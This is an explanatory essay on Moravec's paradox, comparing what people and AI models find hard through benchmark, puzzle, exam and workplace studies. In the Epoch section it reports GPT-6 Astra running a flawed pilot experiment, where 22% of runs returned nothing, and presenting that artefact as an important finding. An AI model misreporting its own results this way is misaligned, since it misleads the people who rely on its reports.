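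A few unusual tests can change a result a great deal. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on a scale that ranks AI models by their scores on 38 benchmarks. With all 38, average people ranked above experts in the subject. Missing data was part of the problem, since the average people had mostly taken common-sense tests and the experts mostly scientific ones. After the lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people but were hard for AI, the groups fell in the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. Because the lab removed those eight to make human and machine difficulty roughly agree, the remaining 30 are no evidence that the two do agree.

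### Studies that come close to a test

Schaal's index covers the whole O*NET list, but it assumes Erdil's theory and so cannot test it. The closest thing to a real test is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. So far they have results for 6,648. GPT-5 wrote six realistic assignments for each task, and the researchers used one or two of these and had five of 41 language models answer each one. People with experience of the occupation, who did not know that the answers came from AI, rated them from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

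The models reached that level 60% of the time. They did slightly worse on tasks that take people longer. Starting from that 60% average, a tenfold increase in task time lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points, whereas an inverse relation would have raised it. Success fell significantly as tasks got longer in about half of the 22 job families and did not rise significantly in any.

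The filter limits what this can show. It removed about 7,000 tasks and was meant to exclude tasks such as mainly physical work, where Moravec would expect people to do well and machines badly. Installation, maintenance and repair was the highest-scoring job family, at 69%, but only because the study covered just the parts of those jobs that a machine can do in writing. The models date from June 2023 to August 2025, so the success rates are out of date, although newer models in the study improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

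Puzzles give a cleaner comparison over a much narrower range. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares which puzzles people and models found harder within five families: arithmetic, mazes, rook puzzles, Minesweeper and Sudoku. The average correlation with human difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. The correlation with human difficulty was positive for every model in every family, 15 in all, but some estimates were very uncertain. For GPT on Sudoku, the estimate was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.58.

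These results count against a general inverse relation, at least for written tasks and puzzles. They don't test Moravec's original claim, because neither study compares reasoning with physical skill. Both studies appeared after Narayanan's essay, so his statement that nobody had tested the paradox needs updating, though it still holds for the full range of human tasks.

### The case of image recognition

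For decades, recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for AI. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning made machines far better at it, and Narayanan notes that people then stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox. The examples are selected over time, because when machines master a task that people find easy, another task replaces it. The current examples therefore always seem to support the paradox.

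Some experts even began to use the opposite rule. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. According to the paper, this rule seriously underestimates how complex unconscious perception is. Still, anyone who based their plans on the inverse relation in 2010 would have been badly surprised by 2016.

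The episode counts less against Moravec's own view. Narayanan says that researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, and that the breakthrough came only when graphics processors were powerful enough to run it. Moravec had measured difficulty by the computation a task needs, and expected machines to master perception once they had enough. But he would not have predicted the order of later events. Machines learned to recognise objects, which a small child can do, more than a decade before they could help prove famous conjectures, which very few adults can do.

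### Closed and open domains

In chess, which Narayanan counts as a closed domain, a program can list every legal move and can always tell when a game is over. The planner STRIPS similarly had a complete list of actions. In an open domain such as law, nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. A contract dispute, for example, may depend on what two people meant by an ordinary word. Narayanan gives IBM's Watson as a later example of a system that performed very well in narrow demonstrations but failed in real use.

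This distinction is a problem for both the strict and the broad versions of the paradox. If reasoning is easy for machines in chess and hard in law, it is not a single category that is easy for machines. Narayanan suggests that much the same things limit machines and people in open domains, such as the limits of medical knowledge and the lack of quick, reliable feedback on legal arguments. If so, human and machine difficulty should tend to be similar in those domains.

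He also wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open domains was "still very much unsolved". By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* reports a top score of 88.56% on a collection of legal reasoning questions, but questions with set answers are a fairly closed form of law. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes a harder test, in which agents use office software for multi-hour tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 leads that test with 75.5%.

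Other tests give much lower figures. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that in July 2026 agents completed only about a quarter of the assignments that working professionals supplied for a UC Berkeley test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best score on GDPx rose from 12% to 19.3% in November. They describe the legal and financial tasks in GDPx as extremely difficult, and answers to those tasks get no partial credit by default. Refusals on safety grounds also lower some models' overall scores.

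A system that completes three-quarters of a set of multi-hour professional tasks has little in common with the brittle programs of the 1970s, so Narayanan's comparison with them no longer works. His narrower claim about replacing experts survives, because none of these tests measures whether a system can do that. In each test, someone has already chosen the assignment, gathered the documents and decided what a good answer must contain, which are often the hardest parts of a lawyer's or scientist's job.

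## The view that data and checkable answers set the order

A task is also easier to score when people decide in advance what a good answer must contain, and some AI researchers think ease of scoring matters more than anything about the people who do the task. They think language models first learn whatever is common in their training text, then improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can mark. Neither the task's difficulty for people nor the age of the skill has a direct effect. On this view, models learn mathematics and programming early because people have written down a great deal of both, and because software can check a proof or run a program. Legal judgment comes later, since no software can tell a wise settlement from a foolish one.

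### Common and rare text

A language model is first trained on passages of ordinary text. At each position, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next in the text. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that p would be higher if the same passage came up again.

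A model can pick up many skills this way. Text that follows "In summary" gives it practice at summarising, and text that follows "17 + 34 =" gives it practice at addition. But the penalties add up over all the text, so a pattern that occurs a million times influences the model far more than one that occurs ten times.

In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted from this that models would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on mechanical tasks where probability should make no difference. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.) They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks.

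One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is the same in both cases. When reversing a list of words, GPT-4 scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in the shift cipher and 11% of improbable ones.

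Probability can interfere with a mechanical task such as decoding a message. Suppose a model reads the coded letters imperfectly, so that the letters alone make the right sentence only 20 times as likely as some wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common, the right one has a 95% chance. If the wrong one is 100 times as common, the odds become 20 to 100, and the right one's chance falls to 17%.

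The frequency of the task itself also matters. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that shifts them by 12, and GPT-4 did well on the first and badly on the second. It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly with a similar formula that has no everyday use.

For a person with pencil and paper, a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, so no measure of human difficulty would have predicted that gap. The result for reversed lists is a little closer to human performance. People also remember a sentence better than a string of unrelated words, and they would probably show a similar pattern when reversing the words from memory.

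McCoy and colleagues asked models for answers directly, without letting them work through the steps, and chose tasks on which they expected errors. Their results therefore show which of two similar tasks is harder for a model, but not how often models make such errors in ordinary use. The researchers did not conclude that models were incapable of these tasks.

Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The same researchers tested an early one, OpenAI's o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1 did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it wrote less reasoning in those cases.

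The calculation above suggests why reasoning helps. If decoding one letter at a time raises the evidence for the right sentence from 20:1 to 2,000:1, that sentence has a 95% chance even against a rival 100 times as common. A model that can run code does better still, because a short program applies any shift equally well.

How often a pattern appears in training text explains the odd failures of 2024 better than it explains what AI can do in late 2026. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that helps find one has gone well beyond common patterns. The second half of the view, about checkable answers, is meant to explain how.

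### What a checker can improve

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. One common method, simplified, has four steps.

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem. It chooses words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A checker gives each right answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. If four are right, the average is 0.25.
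3. The training program subtracts the average, which leaves +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. It adjusts the model's numbers to make the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to those scores.

With 10,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and ten passes through the set, the method requires marking 1.6 million answers. A computer could do this for $1,600, at a tenth of a cent per answer. Specialists who charged $100 an hour and spent half an hour on each answer would cost $80 million.

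Specialists also make mistakes. Suppose half the answers are good, and a grader marks 30% of good answers as bad and 30% of bad ones as good. The average difference in marks between good and bad answers is then 40% of what it would be without errors, and the model needs about six times as many marks to learn as much. More marks don't help if the errors are systematic. For example, a grader who likes confident prose will train a model to write confidently.

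Even a perfect checker is useless if the model never succeeds. When all 16 answers are wrong, each score equals the average, so step 3 gives the model nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is about 0.16%. The view therefore needs both data and checkable answers, because a model has to learn enough from text to succeed sometimes before a checker can improve it.

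The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule in a 2025 essay on the "asymmetry of verification". Some tasks take much longer to do than to check. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a moment to verify, and a large website takes a team years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks take longer to check, such as inventing a diet, which anyone can do in seconds, though showing that it is good for people takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five things that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good answer is, checking is fast, many answers can be checked at once, the check is accurate, and it gives degrees of success instead of only a pass or a fail.

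Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument later that year. He wrote that traditional software automates tasks a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate tasks whose results someone can verify. For this to work, the system must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each. He thought this explained why AI was advancing quickly in mathematics, code and puzzles, but more slowly in creative and strategic work and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with common sense.

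The rule has clear exceptions if it means that anything checkable will soon be easy for AI. A computer can instantly check a guess at a long random password, but a near miss gets the same response as a wild guess, so there is nothing to learn from. Wei restricted his claim to tasks that are possible to solve, and his condition about degrees of success excludes many of the remaining exceptions. These conditions make the rule more accurate but harder to test, because one can explain away AI's failure at a checkable task by pointing to a condition the task doesn't meet.

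Games usually meet Karpathy's conditions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This fits Karpathy's view, although it does not show that anyone trained the models on the game. It fits Narayanan's account equally well, because a game is a closed domain. The two ideas overlap a good deal, since a complete set of rules usually makes results easy to check. They differ over tasks such as finding a fault in a large program, where nobody can list everything that might matter but a test can show whether the repair worked.

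People can also make a task easier for a computer to check. Wei pointed out that an answer key takes work to prepare but makes every later check easy. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes something similar for software projects whose quality is hard to judge. Before starting work, an engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough statement of the goal. Afterwards, an AI turns the finished job into a precise specification and a list of conditions for an automated judge. The engineer can verify that list quickly, having just done the work. If methods like this succeed, a task that looks like a matter of judgment this year may be checkable next year, and the predicted order will change with it.

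### Where it disagrees with the evolutionary view

On this view, a skill's difficulty for machines depends on how much data is available and how easily answers can be checked, rather than on how long ago the skill evolved. The two views often lead to the same predictions, as they do for mathematics and code, so success in those areas can't show which view is right.

| | Well recorded or easy to check | Neither |
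|---|---|---|
| **Recent skill** | Proofs, programs. *Both views: early* | Choosing a research question, advising a client whether to settle. *Evolution: early. Data and checking: late* |
| **Old skill** | Recognising objects, walking in a simulator. *Evolution: late. Data and checking: early* | Winning a stranger's trust face to face. *Both views: late* |

Object recognition is the best-known case in the lower left. The skill is old, but the internet is full of photographs, and by 2012 people had labelled more than a million of them for researchers. A program can check each guess against the label. On the data view, that year's breakthrough was therefore to be expected. A defender of the evolutionary view can reply that naming the object in a photograph is only a small part of seeing. That is true, but the reply redefines the skill after machines have learned it.

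The lower right doesn't help in choosing between the views, because either could explain the results there. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were significantly weaker on challenges that call for strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. The same agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks. Guessing what an opponent will do is an old skill, and Moravec put social interaction on the high peaks of his landscape. That skill is also hard to practise a million times against real people.

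That leaves the upper right, where the evolutionary view expects early success and the other view expects delay. Research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, is an example. Natural selection has had no time to improve it, but finding out whether a line of research was a good choice can take years.

### METR's judgment tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new tests include judgment tasks as well as longer software tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on coverage by MIT Technology Review.

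In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if a design could meet the bar by being competent, even if METR didn't want to run it.

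In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. If so, a computer could easily check a model's scores against the existing human ratings, and a developer could train a model on the task. But the model would be learning to agree with those particular raters, and no independent test can show whether they were right.

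METR had seen a similar contrast within one model. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) wrote that its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on one test, adapted from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit the summary.

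This is roughly what Wei and Karpathy would expect. It counts against the simple form of the evolutionary view, because designing an evaluation and weighing a philosophical argument are recent, abstract skills, unlike seeing and moving. Erdil could answer that machines still acquired these skills before they could do plumbing. On that reading, the evolutionary view still holds as a claim about mental versus physical work, but it explains little about the order within mental work.

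The improvement in evaluation design is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the checking view. No program can mark such a design, yet models went from well below METR's bar to about level with it in a year. Some of the skill may have carried over from checkable tasks, since a model that has run thousands of coding experiments may have learned what makes an experiment fail. Newsroom America calls the extent of this carry-over the central question. Larger models also learn more from text, and developers can train a second model to imitate expert ratings, which costs less than using experts but is less reliable. That week, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original, more checkable ones, but people disagree about what that gap means.

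Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often writes with Narayanan, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Because of that difficulty, skills that are hard to check will seem to arrive later than they do. When a machine finds a proof that a computer can check, people know within days, but they might need years to be sure that a model had developed good research taste.

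### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tried to get around the problem by using tasks its staff already know how to judge. For a round published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It scored the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involve judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test of six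 models, including newer ones from both companies. None met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

Two of the October failures show how broad the term "judgment" is. In one, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, and packed in so much information that the chart no longer communicated well. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The failure fits Wei's account because taste is hard to check automatically, but it fits Moravec's just as well because seeing that a page is cluttered also takes perception.

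The other failure came in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what those models could do. Raising the limit and rerunning the experiment would easily have exposed the mistake, but GPT-6 Astra did not identify the result as one that needed checking. Training on problems that come with a checker may give a model little practice at identifying such results.

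Epoch's results also involve a selection effect. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task is sensible for a test meant to track what machines still find difficult, but it leaves successes out of the results, much as people stopped citing vision as a hard problem for machines once machines had improved at it.

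The standard is also strict, because a task counts as ready to automate only at a score of 100%. If a task has 20 requirements and a worker meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, only 54% of that worker's first drafts will meet them all. Epoch's employees presumably miss a requirement occasionally too, and a colleague catches it.

### Whether judgment is hard for people too

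If people also do badly at judgment tasks, the models' weakness there is not an inversion, because the tasks are hard for both people and models, as Narayanan expects of open domains.

This is quite plausible for research taste. Learning to pick good questions takes years, and experts often disagree about the results. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of them. Many evaluations that people propose presumably fail too. To show that evaluation design is easy for people and hard for AI, researchers would need to have METR's staff score human proposals without knowing who wrote them, then compare the success rates of human and AI proposals.

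The objection is weaker for Epoch's tasks, which its staff do regularly and to their own standard. The same staff would fail nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, which GPT-6 Astra has nearly mastered. A clean chart is far easier than those problems for a professional designer, but harder for the AI. The same is partly true of the philosophical arguments, since people scored them better than models did.

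Such reversals don't need an inverse relation to explain them, however. Suppose human difficulty H and machine difficulty M are connected only through C, how easy a task is to check, and that the connections are linear. Then

r(H, M) = r(H, C) × r(C, M)

where r is the correlation between two quantities. Say that r(C, M) is −0.7, so that checkable tasks are much easier for machines. In a sample of household chores and olympiad problems, the tasks that are harder for people are also easier to check. If r(H, C) is +0.5, human and machine difficulty have a correlation of −0.35, and the sample shows an inverse relation. Professional work may well go the other way, since a senior lawyer's decisions are both harder and less checkable than a junior's. With r(H, C) at −0.5, the correlation is +0.35.

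One cause can therefore produce Moravec's pattern in one set of tasks and its opposite in another, even though human difficulty has no effect on machine performance in either. The numbers are invented, but the view makes a testable prediction. Among tasks that are equally easy to check and equally well recorded, human difficulty should not predict which ones are hard for AI. The puzzles in the previous section are a small test of this, since a computer can check any of them instantly. Within each family, the puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too. Ease of checking may determine which kinds of task AI learns first, but within a kind, something that makes a task hard for people often makes it hard for machines as well.

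## Do questions that are hard for people prove hard for models?

People and models can take the same written test, so researchers can compare how hard each question is for both. On most tests where they have done this, questions that are harder for people are also somewhat harder for models, which is the opposite of the inverse relation. The agreement is usually weak, though, and on some tests ordinary people did well while the best models at the time failed almost completely.

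### Mistakes on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, gave 32 models five kinds of question: sums with numbers of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography, science, and everyday jobs with text, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. For most of these, they used a survey to find a simple feature that matched how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They then put all the questions on one scale from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage of people who would fail. The anagram "efe" scores 18, and an anagram of "acknowledgements" scores 97.

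The models got fewer questions right as the questions got harder for people. The correlations were high for every family of models and every kind of question, except for one family of models on sums. There was no sign of an inverse relation within these five kinds of question.

But the models had almost no range of difficulty in which a user could rely on them. The one exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on science questions of low to medium difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

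A strong correlation between human and model difficulty doesn't prevent a model from making many of its mistakes on easy questions. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones. On 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, it will make about 4.5 mistakes on the easy questions and 6 on the hard ones, so more than 40% of its mistakes will be on easy questions, where the user least expects them.

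In a second survey, people often marked a model's wrong answers as right, even on questions they could tell were difficult. They checked answers reliably only for easy sums and for many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify.

The error rates are out of date, because the newest of these models is from 2023 and none used tools or wrote out long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give a baffling example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but gets 3913 + 92 wrong, whereas the newer models in *Artificial Effort* made no mistakes on short sums. The human scale also measures expected difficulty, which may differ from how often people would really fail.

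### Correlations in newer studies

More recent studies report a correlation for each set of questions, and its sign is easy to misread. If questions that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models, human difficulty correlates negatively with the models' accuracy but positively with machine difficulty.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, had 35 models answer 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems rated on a scale designed for competitions. The correlation between difficulty level and the models' average accuracy at that level was −0.52, so accuracy tended to fall as rated difficulty rose. The published coefficients are consistent with a scale of ten levels, with 34 of the 45 pairs of levels in the expected order and 11 reversed. This is weak evidence on its own, since shuffling ten levels at random would give −0.52 or lower about one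 time in 16.

The comparison across all 2,000 problems is more reliable. The researchers estimated machine difficulty with item response theory, and its correlation with the rating was +0.34. When two of these problems have different ratings, the higher-rated one is harder for the models a little more than 60% of the time.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated machine difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six tests. They found that it had little or no correlation with most measures of human difficulty. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in school word problems. The lowest was −0.28, for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

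That negative number is weak evidence of an inverse relation, because length is a poor guide to how hard a question is for people. For example, the name of Burkina Faso's capital is one word, but most people don't know it. For school science questions, Kordi and colleagues had better measures, including the grade level and experts' ratings of each question as easy, medium or hard. The correlations for those questions were positive but weak.

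Other researchers have used real test-takers' results. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions from a US national school assessment and from Cambridge English exams. They correlated the share of people who answered each question correctly with the probability the model gave to the right answer. A positive correlation is again the ordinary result, meaning that models tend to be less confident in the right answer on questions that people find harder.

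Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models four exams with difficulty figures based on real candidates' results. For one of these, a US licensing exam, more than 300 medical students answered each question. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, used official results from 119,878 exam sittings. They used about 3,200 text-only questions from each of two exams, which students take after their second and fifth years.

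In the table, a positive number always means that questions harder for people were also harder for models.

| Questions | Measure of human difficulty | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics | Rating on a competition scale | 0.34 | Li, Xu and colleagues |
| Standard AI tests | Length, number of steps, grade level, expert rating | −0.28 to 0.56 | Kordi and colleagues |
| English reading, lower intermediate | Learners' failure rate | 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model | Säuberli and colleagues |
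| US history, fourth grade | Expected failure rate of an average pupil | Negative for some models on some questions | Säuberli and colleagues |
| US medical licensing exam | Students' failure rate | 0.13 | Li, Chen and colleagues |
| SAT mathematics | Easy, medium or hard, from candidates' results | 0.39 | Li, Chen and colleagues |
| German medical exams | Students' failure rate | 0.32 and 0.33 | Cirkel and colleagues |

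The history questions are the only case here where a direct measure showed models doing better on what people did worse on. Some models were more confident of the right answer on questions that fourth-graders found harder. But Säuberli and colleagues ran many comparisons on small sets of questions, and expected about 5% of the comparisons to look significant by chance. Fourth-graders may also find a question hard because their class hasn't reached the topic, while a model has read about it many times.

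The German results show how a weak correlation can look like no correlation. Cirkel and colleagues listed the questions that at most 30% of students got right and the questions that at least two of the best models got wrong. For the first exam, these lists had 128 and 93 questions, and 12 were on both. Two unrelated lists would have shared about four (128 × 93 ÷ 3,227), so the overlap, though small and described in the paper as limited, was larger than chance would predict. For the second exam, the overlap was 40 questions, compared with about 20 by chance. Students also did worse than usual on the questions that were hard for models. In the first exam, they got 56% of those right, compared with 71% of all the text-only questions.

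The questions that were hard only for students may also differ in kind from those that were hard only for models. Cirkel and colleagues showed five of the models sample questions from the first exam, without telling them how the questions had been chosen. The models described the questions that were hard only for students as explaining mechanisms and applying basic science. They described the ones that were hard only for models as classifying situations under the right concept, often in psychology or social medicine. The evidence for this difference is only the models' own descriptions.

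### Why the correlations are low

The real agreement between human and machine difficulty may be well above 0.3, because several common statistical problems push these figures towards zero.

One is that most tests cover a narrow range of difficulty. Suppose r is the correlation across a wide collection of questions, and a test has only a fraction u of that collection's spread in human difficulty, measured by the standard deviation. If the relation is linear, the correlation within the test is about

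r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.7 and u = 1/3, this gives 0.31. A medical exam has no questions as easy as naming a colour and none as hard as an open research problem, so its spread of difficulty could easily be a third of the full spread or less. Zhou and colleagues' sums ranged from one digit to 100 digits, which may partly explain their high correlations. Nobody can say what u is, because it depends on which wider collection of questions one has in mind.

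Saturation has a similar effect. Suppose a model fails a share p of the questions, and these are exactly the ones that people find hardest. No closer agreement is possible, yet the correlation between people's ranking and the model's passes and failures is only

r = √(3p(1 − p))

For a model that fails a quarter of the questions, this is 0.75. For one that fails 1%, roughly Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate on the text-only questions in the second German exam, it is 0.17. Pooling many models helps, because weaker ones fail more questions, but it isn't always enough. In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, 76% of the US medical questions were each answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. That leaves few differences in difficulty to rank, and this exam had the lowest correlation of the four.

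Saturation can also be mistaken for inversion. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were easy for nearly all the models. The inverse relation predicts this, but it also predicts that models will fail the questions students find easy. Instead, the models did better than the students on both the hardest and the easiest questions. On each of the four exams, at most 1.3% of the easiest third were failed by most models.

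Memorization may also weaken the agreement, since a model that has seen a question and its answer may answer it correctly however hard it is for people. Cirkel and colleagues cite an estimate that 99% of the questions in one popular medical test are detectable in a large open collection of training text. If memorization were the main reason for the weak agreement, the agreement would probably be much closer on questions the models were unlikely to have seen. The German exam board restricts access to its questions, and the correlation on its exam was higher than on the US exam but still only about a third. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and students.

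Models are also sensitive to wording, perhaps because they remember familiar versions of a problem. Li, Xu and colleagues collected problems that a model had reworded without changing the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on the easy problems and from 62.5% to 44% on the hard ones. The researchers assumed that people would find both versions equally hard, which is plausible but untested.

Errors in the difficulty labels also weaken a correlation. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how well the results of each would agree if the measurement were repeated. A true correlation of 0.7 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 would appear as 0.44. This is a small problem when hundreds of students have answered each question, but it could be a large one for DeepMath's ratings, which appear to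 come from a language model applying the competition scale. When Li, Chen and colleagues asked their models to estimate how hard candidates would find SAT mathematics questions, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.41 with the true difficulty.

Even a careful rating measures something different from a failure rate. An expert may judge how much reasoning a problem takes, but students also fail because they forget a fact, misread the question or run out of time. Disagreement between experts differs from both measures. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools results on AI marking of pupils' short answers, found that agreement between human markers did not predict how closely a model's marks would match theirs. However, that result is about marking answers rather than giving them, and in *CogToM*, the test of social reasoning, models did tend to do better where experts agreed.

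A narrow range, saturation and random errors in the labels shrink a correlation, but they don't normally change its sign. If a general inverse relation held on written tests, studies with these problems would have found many small negative correlations. The studies that used real test-takers found mostly small positive ones.

### Chores and altered puzzles

Exams have few questions that nearly everyone gets right, so they are poorly suited to finding tasks that are easy for people but hard for models. The chores in *Artificial Effort* are more useful because nobody chose them to make models fail.

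Each of the 23 models tried eight tasks 20 times. They were good at addition and decoding letters, and also at finding two numbers in a grid that add up to ten (98%) and continuing a number sequence (90%). They averaged only 27% at counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits and 37% at copying nine symbols and spaces from an image, tasks that most people can do if they are careful.

These averages overstate how hard the chores are for AI. The best model at counting zeros scored 85%, and the best at copying symbols scored 75%. The researchers also showed every task as an image and limited each response, including any reasoning, to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that checked 150 digits one by one might have reached that limit before finishing. The experiment compares models only with each other, so it cannot provide a correlation between human and model difficulty.

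*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer inversion by changing a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

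They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. Adding two has the same effect on a remainder after division by three as subtracting one, so all three remainders change by the same amount, modulo three. Two colours that start with different remainders will therefore always have different remainders. The starting remainders are 1, 0 and 2, so no two colours can ever both reach zero.

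The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

All ten models did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals:

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

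The models often gave the argument for the famous puzzle when it no longer applied. On 22 of the 97 easy versions, o1 got the answer wrong with a solution nearly identical to the original one. To find out whether the models could follow the easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy versions in new settings, for example with football fans in place of chameleons. Every model they tested on these did better. o1 rose from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%, so the familiar wording had caused at least some of the errors.

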